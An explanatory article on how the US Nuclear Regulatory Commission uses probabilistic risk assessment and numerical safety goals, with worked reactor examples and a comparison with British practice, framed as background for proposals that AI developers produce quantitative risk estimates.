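# Risk-informed regulation and proposals to require numerical risk estimates from AI developers

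## What is a risk estimate, and what makes regulation risk-informed?

In risk-informed regulation, the regulator of a hazardous technology weighs numerical estimates of risk together with fixed engineering rules. The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's civilian reactors, adopted this approach as general policy in 1995. The estimates come from probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a structured account of what can go wrong in a plant, how likely it is and how bad the consequences would be. The company that holds the plant's licence (the licensee) usually builds the PRA.

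Some researchers now want the companies that train the most capable AI models to produce estimates of the same kind. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) outline a system in which regulators require developers to model the risks, independent experts audit the risk models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. Whether that is a good idea depends heavily on what a risk estimate represents in the nuclear case and how much nuclear regulators rely on it when making decisions.

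### Risk as a list of scenarios

Engineers distinguish risk from hazard, which is a source of danger. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) give the example of the ocean, a hazard that poses a great risk to someone crossing it in a rowboat but a small one to someone in a large liner. Risk therefore depends on safeguards as well as on the hazard, and more safeguards can reduce it, but never to zero.

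Their formal definition starts from three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of them:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

People often shorten this to "probability times consequence", which Kaplan and Garrick call misleading. One chance in ten of a single death and one chance in a million of 100,000 deaths both equal 0.1 expected deaths, but few people would treat them as the same risk. The NRC's *White Paper on Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation* (1999) is less critical and accepts the product as compatible with the three questions and covered by them. The difference hardly matters for everyday accidents, but it matters for catastrophes because the product doesn't show how large the possible loss is.

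A list of scenarios can also be incomplete. Critics raised this against the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first systematic attempt to put probabilities on reactor accidents. They argued that no finite analysis can cover the infinite number of possible scenarios, and that the accident to worry about is the one nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accept this and propose adding a category for "everything else". Analysts would estimate its probability from whatever evidence they have, including the fact that nothing in that category has happened yet. Kaplan and Garrick add that the alternatives to nuclear power have unlisted scenarios too, so incompleteness alone does not justify rejecting reactors. Both replies are fair, but the probability of the extra category is still a matter of judgment.

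Kaplan and Garrick also distinguish frequency from probability. They use "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials, which one could in principle count, and "probability" for a measure of a state of knowledge. Core damage in a reactor is so rare that, as the NRC notes, there is little or no data on it, and analysts have to predict its frequency from a model. The result is expressed as accidents per year, but it represents what the analysts believe the count would be.

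### A PRA in miniature

The model represents a rare accident as a combination of more common events, for which records exist. For example, a hypothetical reactor might lose its normal cooling once every ten years on average. Analysts call this kind of disturbance an initiating event, and its frequency here is 0.1 per year. The reactor has two backup safety systems, and either one alone can keep the core cool. System A fails 1 time in 100 when needed (probability 0.01), and system B fails 1 time in 50 (0.02).

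The analyst draws an event tree, a diagram that branches at each system depending on whether it works or fails, and multiplies the numbers along each path. The failure probabilities come from fault trees, which break a system's failure down into causes such as a pump that does not start or a valve that an operator leaves shut. If systems A and B fail independently, the accident frequency is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.00002 per year, or one accident in 50,000 years of operation.

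Now suppose that a tenth of A's failures come from a cause that also disables B, such as a technician reassembling both pumps wrongly. Each time the plant needs the two systems, this shared cause disables both with probability 0.001. A still fails 1 time in 100 and B 1 time in 50, so testing each separately would give the same results as before. But the probability that both fail is now 0.001 from the shared cause, plus about 0.00017 (0.009 × 0.019) from unrelated failures. Multiplying the total by 0.1 gives roughly 0.00012 accidents per year, or one in about 8,500 years, which is almost six times the frequency without the shared cause.

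| After the initiating event | Per year, if failures are independent | Per year, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Both systems work | 0.09702 | 0.09712 |
| A works, B fails | 0.00198 | 0.00188 |
| A fails, B works | 0.00098 | 0.00088 |
| Both fail: accident | 0.00002 | 0.00012 |

The shared cause also changes what is worth fixing. Making system B ten times as reliable would cut the accident frequency by 90 per cent if the failures were independent, but by only about 14 per cent while the shared cause remains.

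Engineers call this common-cause failure, and real PRAs include it. The simplest method, the beta factor model, assigns a fixed share of a component's failures to a cause that disables the whole group, much as the example does. The share is hard to estimate because data are limited. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), the handbook for the agency's risk analysts, counts 341 common-cause events in the agency's database for 1989 to 2021. Those records mostly support estimates for similar parts within one system. The NRC's plant models generally leave out causes that affect different systems at once, and the handbook acknowledges that this understates risk.

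Using different types of equipment does not remove the problem either. The auxiliary feedwater system at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee had both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps so that one fault should not stop both types, but in 1998 the packing failed on both. The NRC still advises its analysts against modelling such cases explicitly, because there are so few records that doing so would add more uncertainty than insight. It has them treat the possibility as an uncertainty in the result instead.

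### From core damage to public harm

A PRA for a real plant repeats the exercise for many initiating events. The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* divides the work into three levels. A Level 1 PRA estimates the core damage frequency (CDF) by adding up the frequencies of all accident sequences that end with a damaged core. The NRC's exact definition of CDF covers combinations of initiating events, hardware failures and human errors that uncover the core with no reflooding imminent. If the invented reactor had no other route to core damage, its CDF would be 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year assuming independent failures, and about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ per year with the shared cause included.

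Core damage may not hurt anyone outside the plant, because a containment building surrounds the reactor. A Level 2 PRA models what happens in the containment after core damage and estimates how often radioactivity escapes, how much escapes and when. One result is the large early release frequency (LERF), which covers only accidents with a significant, unmitigated release before people nearby have effectively evacuated, so that early health effects are possible. If the containment of the invented plant fails early in 1 out of 20 core damage accidents, its LERF is 10⁻⁶ per year, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶ with the shared cause. The Level 1 error therefore makes the LERF wrong by the same factor.

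Level 3 adds the weather, the surrounding population and the evacuation, and estimates deaths, cancers, contaminated land and economic costs. According to the NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project*, only this level estimates the risk to the public, and it does so in the same terms as the agency's numerical safety goals. CDF and LERF are proxies for that risk. The NRC also adds a fourth question to the original three, which is how confident the analysts are in their answers. A CDF reported without a range doesn't show this.

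### Rules that hold whatever the probability

The NRC acknowledged in 1999 that it had developed most of its regulations without quantitative risk estimates, relying instead on experience, testing and expert judgement. The typical rule is deterministic, meaning that the plant must meet it however unlikely the event is. The regulator picks a set of design basis accidents, and the licensee has to show that the plant's safety systems can prevent or contain the consequences of each. In the NRC's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, for example, loss-of-coolant accidents range up to a complete break of the largest pipe in the reactor's cooling circuit. The licensee has to meet the requirement even if such a break is extremely unlikely.

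Regulators do consider probability, but at an earlier stage and without a number. The NRC's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995), the policy statement that committed the agency to wider use of PRA, gives the example of reactor vessel rupture, which regulators left off the list of design basis accidents because they considered it too improbable.

The single failure criterion requires the designer to assume that something else fails in addition to the accident. *International Context Regarding Application Of Single Failure Criterion (SCF) For New Reactors* (Bašić and Vrbanić, 2016) gives the usual definition of a single failure, which is a failure that leaves a system or component unable to perform its safety function, together with any further failures that result. For example, the NRC applies the criterion to a plant's on-site electricity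 supplies, including batteries, which must have enough independence and redundancy to work even if a single failure occurs.

The invented reactor passes this test because either A or B can cool the core alone. It would still pass if each system failed one time in three, although the plant would then have an accident about every 90 years. A PRA adds coverage of multiple and common-cause failures, which the NRC described in 1995 as going beyond the single failure requirements. The deterministic rule has the advantage that it protects the public even if the 0.01 and the 0.02 are badly wrong.

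Two older engineering principles work in the same way. The first, defence in depth, means having several independent layers of protection, so that the failure of one does not cause an accident. In a nuclear plant, these layers include sound pipes, emergency cooling, a containment and an evacuation plan. When the NRC compiled a glossary of risk terms in 2013, it found no consensus on what defence in depth means and declined to write an official definition, since that would have been a policy decision for the Commissioners. Independence is the demanding part of the principle because, as the arithmetic of shared causes shows, two layers provide much less protection if one mistake can disable both.

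A safety margin is the difference between the load that engineers expect a component to bear and the load at which it would fail. If calculations put the highest pressure in a containment at 3 bar and the structure can withstand 4 bar, the 1 bar margin allows for errors in the calculation.

### Risk-informed and risk-based

In risk-based regulation, the regulator decides using the risk estimate alone. In risk-informed regulation, the regulator considers the estimate alongside deterministic requirements, defence in depth and safety margins, and may refuse a proposal even if its estimated risk is acceptable.

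Suppose the owner of the hypothetical reactor proposes to remove system B and replace system A with a new one that fails 1 time in 5,000. The accident frequency is 0.1 × 0.0002 = 0.00002 per year, the same as with two independent systems. A risk-based regulator would have no grounds to object, but a risk-informed regulator would notice that the plant now fails the single failure criterion and that its safety depends on one machine and one estimate of that machine's reliability.

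In 1999 the NRC rejected the risk-based approach for reactors, arguing that it relies on PRA results more heavily than their uncertainties allow. Completeness was one uncertainty it named, and human behaviour is another. In its 1995 statement the NRC conceded that PRA methods were not fully developed for errors of commission, in which an operator actively does the wrong thing, or for the influence of management and organisation. It also argued that deterministic rules have the same gaps in knowledge. Regulators tried to cover those gaps with requirements they hoped were conservative, and a PRA at least reveals some of them. That is a good reason to do the analysis, but it does not show that the final number should settle a decision.

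The term "risk-informed" still covers a range of approaches. The NRC places it on a spectrum between purely deterministic and risk-based regulation, with the exact position depending on the details of each issue. Risk estimates can justify relaxing an unnecessarily strict rule or adding a new one. When the NRC consulted on its policy in 1995, one commenter feared a bias towards deregulation and another feared an extra layer of regulation. The argument has continued, and in September 2026 the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor rules. gHale reported in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026) that the changes would eliminate outdated requirements and make more use of risk-informed approaches.

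### The terms on the AI side

Laws on AI single out frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and each law sets its own threshold for which companies count. The EU AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for the large-scale risks specific to these models, and developers that sign the EU's code of practice are expected to model those risks. Touzet and colleagues define AI risk almost exactly as engineers define risk, as the likelihood of events that AI causes or makes worse combined with the severity of their outcomes. The engineering method is harder to apply to AI than the definition is. An analyst can break the invented reactor down into systems whose failures have been recorded at other plants. But AI developers, as Touzet and colleagues point out, have no complete blueprint of a model's internal logic, which emerges from training on data.

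Developers can measure a model's capabilities more easily than its risks, and this has led to two sorts of limit. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers further safeguards or a decision, for instance the ability to guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm, for instance less than one chance in 10,000 per year that misuse of the model kills more than a thousand people. Touzet and colleagues argue that capabilities are sources of risk and not risks themselves, so a test score is only one input to a risk model. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, a capability is a hazard. A model has the same abilities whether it is kept behind strict access controls or anyone can download it, but the risks are different. A developer can check a capability threshold by testing the model, but to check a risk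 threshold it must also estimate who would try to misuse the model, how often they would succeed and how much harm would follow.

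## How did nuclear regulators decide how safe is safe enough?

For its first two decades, civilian nuclear power in the United States had no official figure for how low the accident risk should be. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 calls for "adequate protection" of public health and safety, but Congress left the phrase for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, to define. The AEC relied on deterministic requirements. According to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, regulators in this period did not directly address how safe was safe enough or quantify the risk they were accepting, and they had no method for quantifying it before 1975.

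Some engineers proposed numerical limits anyway. In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority suggested limiting the frequency of accidents according to how much radioactive iodine they would release. In 1973 staff at the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) suggested that serious accidents should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation.

### The Reactor Safety Study

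The first attempt to calculate the risk grew out of small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971, which suggested that emergency cooling systems might not work as well as engineers had assumed. The AEC tried and failed to keep the results from the public and Congress. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006), Senator John Pastore then asked the AEC for a probabilistic evaluation of reactor safety. A first report contained no probabilities, so in the summer of 1972 the AEC started the Reactor Safety Study under Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor. The AEC also told Congress that the study would inform its advice on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what reactor operators must pay after an accident. The AEC had an interest in a low estimate because the law required it to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it.

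Regulators initially accepted the study's results and used its totals to reassure the public. In *Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, L. Manning Muntzing told Rasmussen that the AEC's regulatory staff found parts of the draft's consequence calculations optimistic but substantially agreed that the risk was very low and smaller than most other risks people face. The NRC, which took over regulation in 1975, published the final version that October. In its press release, it put the chance that a reactor accident would kill someone living near a plant at one in five billion per year.

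Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the NRC, had misgivings about the study, especially its executive summary. In response, the NRC appointed a review group in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis, with members chosen to represent a wide range of views on nuclear safety. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the study's probability of a core melt was too high or too low. They were certain that its error bands were too narrow, but could not say by how much. They blamed thin data, poor statistics and an inadequate treatment of common-cause failures. Some errors made reactors look safer than they were, while others, such as failing to credit operators' ability to improvise during an accident, made them look more dangerous. The group was also unconvinced that fires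 and earthquakes added as little to the risk as Rasmussen's team had concluded.

Lewis and colleagues also found the calculations so hard to follow that outside experts could not review them properly. They judged that the executive summary described the study poorly and understated the consequences of accidents and the uncertainty in the probabilities.

Even so, the group called the method of event trees and fault trees sound and urged the NRC to use it more. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that it could ever show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could establish. His doubt is hard to dismiss, because a fleet that has run for 500 reactor-years would very probably have had no meltdown whether the true frequency was one in 10,000 reactor-years or one in a million. An analyst could not use the fleet's record to decide between those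 two estimates.

In January 1979 the Commission, the group of commissioners who head the NRC, accepted these findings. Hendrie (1979), its chairman, sent Congress a statement that withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary. The commissioners added that they did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. They continued to support PRA as a method, however, and gave the staff detailed instructions on using it:

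- The staff could use PRA to compare designs or to rank accident sequences by importance.
- They could not use it to estimate the absolute failure probability of a subsystem without adequate data. They also had to quantify the uncertainty or be able to support a conservative analysis.
- They could not make the study's probabilities the principal basis for any regulatory decision.
- Whenever they compared its overall results with other risks, they had to state how uncertain those results were.

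The staff also had to find out how far earlier licensing decisions had relied on the study, and to send out future copies only with the Lewis report attached.

The preference for relative over absolute numbers makes sense when one error affects both sides of a comparison. If an analyst overestimates how often a reactor loses its normal cooling, two designs that respond to the same event will both look worse, but their ranking will stay the same. Rankings can be wrong too, however. In the invented reactor of the previous section, overlooking a shared cause of failure made an improvement to system B look several times more valuable than it was.

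### What Three Mile Island changed

On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the Commission's statement, design problems and human errors led to a partial core meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Rasmussen's team had identified this type of accident sequence as a significant contributor to the risk of core damage, and had found that small coolant leaks, routine disturbances and human errors mattered a great deal. Lewis and colleagues had complained in 1978 that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect these findings. The accident therefore supported using PRA to find weak points, but it could not confirm the study's overall risk estimates, because a single accident is compatible with a wide range of frequencies.

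Until then the NRC had used probabilities in licensing only for specialised questions such as whether aircraft, tornadoes or floods made a site unsuitable. Two inquiries into the accident pressed it to go further. A presidential commission under John Kemeny recommended continuing studies of the probability and consequences of accidents. The NRC's own inquiry, under the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, recommended supplementing the analysis of design basis accidents with quantitative risk assessment, and noted that the agency had been slow to adopt it. The NRC's first safety measures after the accident were still deterministic.

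Both inquiries also wanted the NRC to explain more clearly what level of safety it was trying to achieve. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), the agency's expert panel, had already recommended numerical goals in May 1979. It acknowledged that risk was difficult to quantify and expected engineering judgement to remain the main basis for many decisions, but thought that goals would provide a standard to guide that judgement.

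### Choosing the goals

In 1980, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) proposed trial safety criteria for nuclear plants. For each kind of risk, it set an upper limit, above which a plant would be unacceptable, and a lower goal. A plant that met these criteria would still have to reduce risk further wherever reasonably achievable. The committee suggested spending up to $1 million to avert a delayed cancer death and $5 million to avert an early death. It also gave extra weight to accidents that would kill many people at once.

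The ACRS based some of these numbers on a comparison with coal. It cited estimates that pollution from a coal plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every ten billion kilowatt-hours, a little more electricity than a large reactor generates in a year. It proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths for a nuclear plant producing the same amount of electricity, and a goal of fewer than two.

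Industry proposals varied widely. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, suggested limiting the most exposed individual's risk of death to one in 100,000 per year. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, proposed an upper bound of about one in 10,000 and a design target of one in 100 million. This disagreement was about how much risk people should have to accept, so better accident models could not have settled it.

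The Commission published a draft policy in 1982 and a revised version in 1983, which it tested for two years. During the trial, it barred the staff from using the policy's goals in licensing. The staff compared the goals with some past regulatory decisions and found the two generally consistent, although the result depended on how they applied the goals and handled uncertainty.

The final policy statement of August 1986 sets two qualitative goals. The individual goal is that people should be protected enough from the consequences of plant operation that "individuals bear no significant additional risk to life and health". The societal goal is that the risk to society should be comparable to or less than the risk of generating electricity by viable competing technologies, and should not add significantly to other societal risks.

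Two quantitative health objectives support these goals. The prompt-death objective limits the average risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident, for individuals within one mile of the site boundary, to 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents to which Americans are generally exposed. The cancer objective limits the risk of fatal cancer from plant operation, for the population within ten miles, to 0.1 per cent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

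To turn the percentages into frequencies, one needs the background risks. In the 1980s, roughly 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year and roughly 2 in 1,000 died of cancer. Taking 0.1 per cent of each gives:

Prompt death: 0.001 × (5 × 10⁻⁴) = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year, or 5 in 10 million

Cancer death: 0.001 × (2 × 10⁻³) = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year, or 2 in a million

The choice of 0.1 per cent was a judgement. The Commission thought it low enough that people living or working near a plant would have no special concern. It also said that a risk above 0.1 per cent would not necessarily be significant.

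Both objectives measure an average person's risk, not the number of people an accident could kill. Suppose the only serious accident possible at a plant happens once in a million years and gives a fatal cancer to half the people within ten miles. Each person's risk is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year, a quarter of what the cancer objective permits. That risk is the same whether 1,000 or 100,000 people live there, although the accident would kill 500 people in the smaller community and 50,000 in the larger. The ACRS had pointed out in 1985 that the cancer objective was really a limit on individual risk because it took no account of the number of people affected. The societal goal therefore has no numerical objective of its own, and the final objectives give no extra weight to accidents with many deaths.

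The policy has other gaps. In 1983 the Commission excluded sabotage because it saw no basis for measuring the risk. Many of the risk thresholds proposed for AI cover deliberate misuse, which raises the same difficulty. The goals also leave out land contamination, which the NRC's staff recognised as a major consequence of the Chernobyl accident of 1986. In 2000 the staff advised against a numerical goal for it because their tools for predicting contamination were too weak. When the question came up again after the Fukushima accident of 2011, the Commission updated its cost-benefit guidance instead of setting a goal.

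### How core damage and large releases became stand-ins

A licensee needs a Level 3 PRA to compare its plant directly with the health objectives. The NRC wanted something simpler that depended only on the plant, not its surroundings.

One candidate was a core melt frequency of one in 10,000 per reactor-year, which the ACRS had proposed in 1980. The ACRS chose this number because it thought engineers would struggle to demonstrate a much lower frequency with confidence, given earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures. It therefore wanted a separate limit on releases after a melt. The Atomic Industrial Forum reached the same number by asking that accidents as serious as Three Mile Island happen only about once in several decades across all the reactors it expected to operate.

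The Commission left the core melt figure out of the 1986 policy and asked the staff to examine a different guideline, under which a large release of radioactivity should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. It did not define "large", so the staff worked on a definition until 1993. The Commission let them stop after they concluded that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives.

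In 1990, the commissioners endorsed a core damage frequency (CDF) of once in 10,000 reactor-years as a useful benchmark for judging rules on accident prevention. For new designs of conventional reactors, they also accepted the objective that containment should have no more than a one-in-ten chance of failing after core damage. Together, these imply a containment failure no more than once in 100,000 reactor-years.

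The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research group, introduced the term large early release frequency (LERF) in 1995. In 1997 the NRC's staff adopted it in the draft of Regulatory Guide 1.174, their guidance on changes to a plant's licence, and set the guideline at one in 100,000 per reactor-year. According to the NRC history, existing PRA results suggested this would be low enough to meet the prompt-death objective without being unnecessarily strict.

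The connection is easy to check. If large early releases happen 10⁻⁵ times per year and the prompt-death objective is 5 × 10⁻⁷, the two agree when an average person within a mile has a 5 per cent chance of dying in such a release:

5 × 10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻⁵ = 0.05

If the chance of death is lower, a plant that meets the LERF guideline also meets the objective. The equivalent calculation for cancer is 2 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ 10⁻⁴ = 0.02, so a CDF of one in 10,000 is sufficient if core damage gives an average person within ten miles no more than a 2 per cent chance of fatal cancer. Whether these conditions are met depends on how well the containment holds, where people live and how quickly they leave, so anyone who uses CDF and LERF as stand-ins for the objectives is making assumptions about all three.

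The invented reactor shows how much risk estimates can depend on what an analyst includes in the model. The shared cause raised the reactor's CDF almost sixfold, from well within the benchmark to just outside it, while its LERF stayed within the guideline. An analyst who missed the shared cause would have reported that the plant met both.

Real estimates may be off by more than that. In a 1984 review, the NRC put the uncertainty in core melt frequencies at roughly a factor of ten for accidents that begin inside the plant, and at a factor of 10 to 30 in either direction for fires, floods and earthquakes. Under the 1986 policy, the staff are to use mean estimates when they apply the health objectives, but also to examine the range of uncertainty and its main causes.

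### Why the goals are not legal limits

The legal test for a licence is still adequate protection, and the NRC presumes that a plant provides it if the plant complies with the regulations. The safety goals are meant for judging the regulations themselves. In the late 1980s, the ACRS argued that the staff should check whether plants as a class meet the goals and change the rules if they do not. The Commission agreed in 1990 that the staff should use the goals for plants in general and not for decisions about specific licences. It said it had not turned the numbers into licensing standards because PRA results are uncertain.

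A plant whose risk exceeds a safety goal is therefore not breaking the law, and plants must follow every regulation even if they meet the goals. Regulators can consider information about the goals in a licensing decision but cannot base the decision on it alone.

The goals still matter because the staff use them to judge when the risk from plants is low enough that further regulation is unnecessary. The NRC (1998) noted that in 1990 the Commission had told the staff to use the goals to define "how safe is safe enough", although the policy statement contains no such instruction. In practice, the goals help restrain new requirements. The Commission was also reluctant to tighten them. When reactor designers adopted a core damage target of one in 100,000 for new plants, the Commission applauded them but refused to make the figure a requirement.

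In *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (2001), William Travers, the NRC's senior staff official, wrote that the 1986 policy was "not a regulation" but had influenced various regulatory actions. He recommended a revised version that included the CDF and LERF figures. The Commission declined to issue it, so the two numbers the staff use most often have never been part of the formal safety goals.

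### The 1995 policy on PRA

The NRC could compare risk estimates with the goals, but in the 1980s many plants had no PRA. In 1988 the agency asked every licensee to look for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. It did not require a PRA, but most licensees did one. A study of five plants that the NRC published in 1990 estimated core melt frequencies between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 per year. The staff began to use such results more often, and in 1991 the ACRS complained that they did so inconsistently, particularly in how they treated uncertainty.

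The NRC's policy statement of August 1995 was partly a response to this. The NRC committed to using PRA in all regulatory matters as far as the methods and data allowed. Estimates had to be as realistic as practicable, with supporting data open to public review. The staff were to use the safety goals, taking uncertainty into account, when deciding whether existing plants as a group needed new requirements.

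The agency could now use risk estimates to help justify rule changes, whereas in 1979 its staff could use PRA mainly for comparisons. But it rejected a suggestion to use the safety goals to exempt individual plants from requirements, and it would not let PRA results determine how seriously it treated violations. The policy also did not require licensees to produce a PRA. A few months earlier, the Commission had concluded that the industry's plant studies did not provide a complete basis for regulatory decisions.

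### The British alternative

The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which licenses nuclear sites in Great Britain, uses two numbers for each kind of risk. Its *Safety Assessment Principles* (2014) call the higher one the basic safety level and the lower one the basic safety objective. For a member of the public's risk of death from accidents at a site, the level is one in 10,000 per year and the objective is one in a million. For accidents that kill 100 or more people, immediately or eventually, the level is one in 100,000 per year and the objective is one in 10 million.

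ONR expects a new facility to meet at least the upper levels. Its inspectors generally do not press for further improvements once the risk is below the lower objective, but British law still requires the operator to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable, however low the estimate. The operator must adopt a safety measure unless the cost, time and trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

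The British lower objective for individuals is similar in size to the American health objectives, but a British operator that meets it still has to consider whether it could reasonably do more. An American regulator can stop adding requirements once a plant meets the safety goals. The British disaster target also covers accidents that would kill many people while adding little to the average risks used in the American goals. If an accident that would kill 50,000 people were expected once in a million years, its frequency would be ten times the British lower objective for disasters, so inspectors would have reason to press for improvements even though each person's risk was small.

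The ACRS proposal of 1980 had the same basic structure, with an upper limit, a lower goal and a duty to do whatever was reasonably achievable. The Commission kept the duty in its 1982 draft but removed it from the societal goal in 1983. It then limited the cost-benefit test to plants that did not meet the objectives, and in 1986 left the test out of the policy. The separate American rules on radiation exposure kept the duty much longer. In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed replacing it with requirements that focus on compliance with fixed dose limits.

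## How does a risk number enter a licensing decision?

A nuclear plant's licensing basis is the set of regulations, licence conditions and commitments that the plant has to meet. Licensees often ask to change it, for instance to test a valve less frequently. Since 1998 they have been able to support such requests with risk estimates by following the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174. The current version is *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018).

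The method is voluntary. NRC staff generally use traditional engineering analysis alone to decide requests that fit positions they have already approved. If a request goes beyond those positions, they may ask for risk information. The licensee can decline and have the request judged on engineering grounds, unless new information reveals an unforeseen hazard or a much greater chance of a known one. To encourage licensees to use the method, the NRC (1997) planned to give priority to requests for lighter requirements if they included risk information. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) note in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* that the NRC has since adopted the guide's approach and criteria in other areas.

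### The five principles

The licensee has to show that its proposed change satisfies five principles:

1. The plant will still comply with the regulations, unless the licensee is openly asking for an exemption.
2. The change is consistent with defence in depth.
3. The plant keeps sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the intent of the NRC's safety goal policy.
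5. The licensee will monitor the effects of the change.

Only the limit on risk increases depends directly on the numbers from a PRA. For defence in depth, the NRC asks the licensee to work through seven considerations:

- whether the layers of protection stay in reasonable balance
- whether the plant would rely too much on procedures in place of equipment
- whether safety systems keep enough redundancy, independence and diversity
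- whether defences against common-cause failure remain adequate
- whether several physical barriers still hold back the radioactive material
- whether defences against human error are sufficient
- whether the plant still meets the intent of its design criteria.

A licensee can use PRA results to support its case that the layers are in balance, but not as its only argument. The NRC's reason is that defence in depth also protects against failures nobody has foreseen, which are missing from the PRA.

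The licensee shows that safety margins are sufficient by demonstrating that the plant meets the approved engineering codes and that its safety analysis still meets the acceptance criteria. It can also propose new criteria if they leave enough room for errors in the analysis and data.

Monitoring tests whether the equipment performs as well as the licensee assumed. The NRC worries most about changes that affect a large class of components at once, because unexpected wear could produce many failures, including common-cause failures. It expects a licensee to phase in such changes slowly when uncertainty is high. The licensee keeps the monitoring results on site for inspectors and does not have to report them.

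Judging defence in depth and safety margins takes a lot of discretion. The NRC's advisory committee, the ACRS, reviewed a plan to let licensees approve some low-risk changes themselves (*Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, 2026). The committee found that the draft guidance gave significant detail on acceptable frequencies but little on how to decide whether margins and defence in depth were still acceptable. NRC staff currently check those judgements when they review a request under Regulatory Guide 1.174.

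### The acceptance regions

To apply the limit on risk increases, the NRC sorts requests into three regions by how much they would raise CDF and LERF. All figures are per reactor-year.

| Region | Increase in CDF | Increase in LERF | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| III (very small) | Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ | NRC considers the request without requiring a calculation of total risk |
| II (small) | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | NRC considers the request only if total CDF is below 10⁻⁴ and total LERF is below 10⁻⁵ |
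| I | Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ | NRC would not normally consider the request |

The licensee has to pass both tests. A change that clearly lowers CDF and LERF satisfies this principle whatever the plant's total risk. Even for a very small increase, total risk matters if there are signs that it is well above the benchmarks of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵. The licensee may then have to explain why it should not be reducing risk instead.

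The limits on total risk come from the safety goals. The NRC explained in *Use of PRA in Plant-Specific Reactor Regulatory Activities* (1998), the notice that announced the guide, that it took the limits on increases from its rules for judging new requirements. Under those rules, a safety problem that adds less than 10⁻⁵ to CDF is generally too minor to justify analysing a new requirement for existing plants, assuming the containment works reasonably well. The largest increase in CDF that a licensee can normally make in one request is therefore about the same size as a problem the NRC usually wouldn't require it to fix.

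The NRC calls the boundaries between regions indicative and draws them with graduated shading, so staff have discretion on either side. Technical reviewers and managers examine a request more closely the nearer it comes to a boundary. They ask which accidents contribute most to the result, whether the analysts modelled those accidents realistically, and whether the licensee could get the same benefit with less added risk.

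The LERF test does not work in some shutdown conditions, when the containment is not functioning. Core damage could then lead straight to a release, so the NRC lets licensees apply a stricter CDF guideline, such as 10⁻⁵, instead.

### A request to keep a generator out of service

Suppose a plant has a CDF of 4 × 10⁻⁵ per year and two diesel generators that power its safety systems if the grid fails. Its licence allows one generator to be out of service for three days before the reactor must shut down. The licensee wants 14 days so it can overhaul a generator while the reactor is running.

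The PRA puts CDF at 2 × 10⁻⁴ per year while a generator is out. The licensee expects to use an average of seven extra days a year, so the increase is:

(2 × 10⁻⁴ − 4 × 10⁻⁵) × 7/365 ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶ per year

This increase is between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, which puts the request in Region II. The plant's new total of 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ is below 10⁻⁴, so the NRC can consider the request.

The licensee must also estimate LERF. If the containment fails early in 1 in 20 core damage accidents, the change adds 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to a LERF of 2 × 10⁻⁶, and the request is in Region II on this measure too. But a loss of all power might also disable equipment that protects the containment. If half of the additional accidents led to a large early release, LERF would rise by 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, and the NRC would not normally consider the request, even though the CDF result was the same.

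The plant's total risk also matters. If its CDF were 3 × 10⁻⁴ and the longer outages still added 3 × 10⁻⁶, the plant would fail the Region II condition. The licensee could cut its request to about two extra days a year, which would add roughly 9 × 10⁻⁷, an increase that counts as very small. It would still have to explain why it was not lowering a CDF three times the benchmark.

At the original plant, the request passes the numerical test, and the licensee turns to the other principles. It has to show that the plant still complies with the rules on emergency power, that the remaining generator can carry the necessary equipment with enough margin, and that the benefit of the longer outage is in proportion to the added risk.

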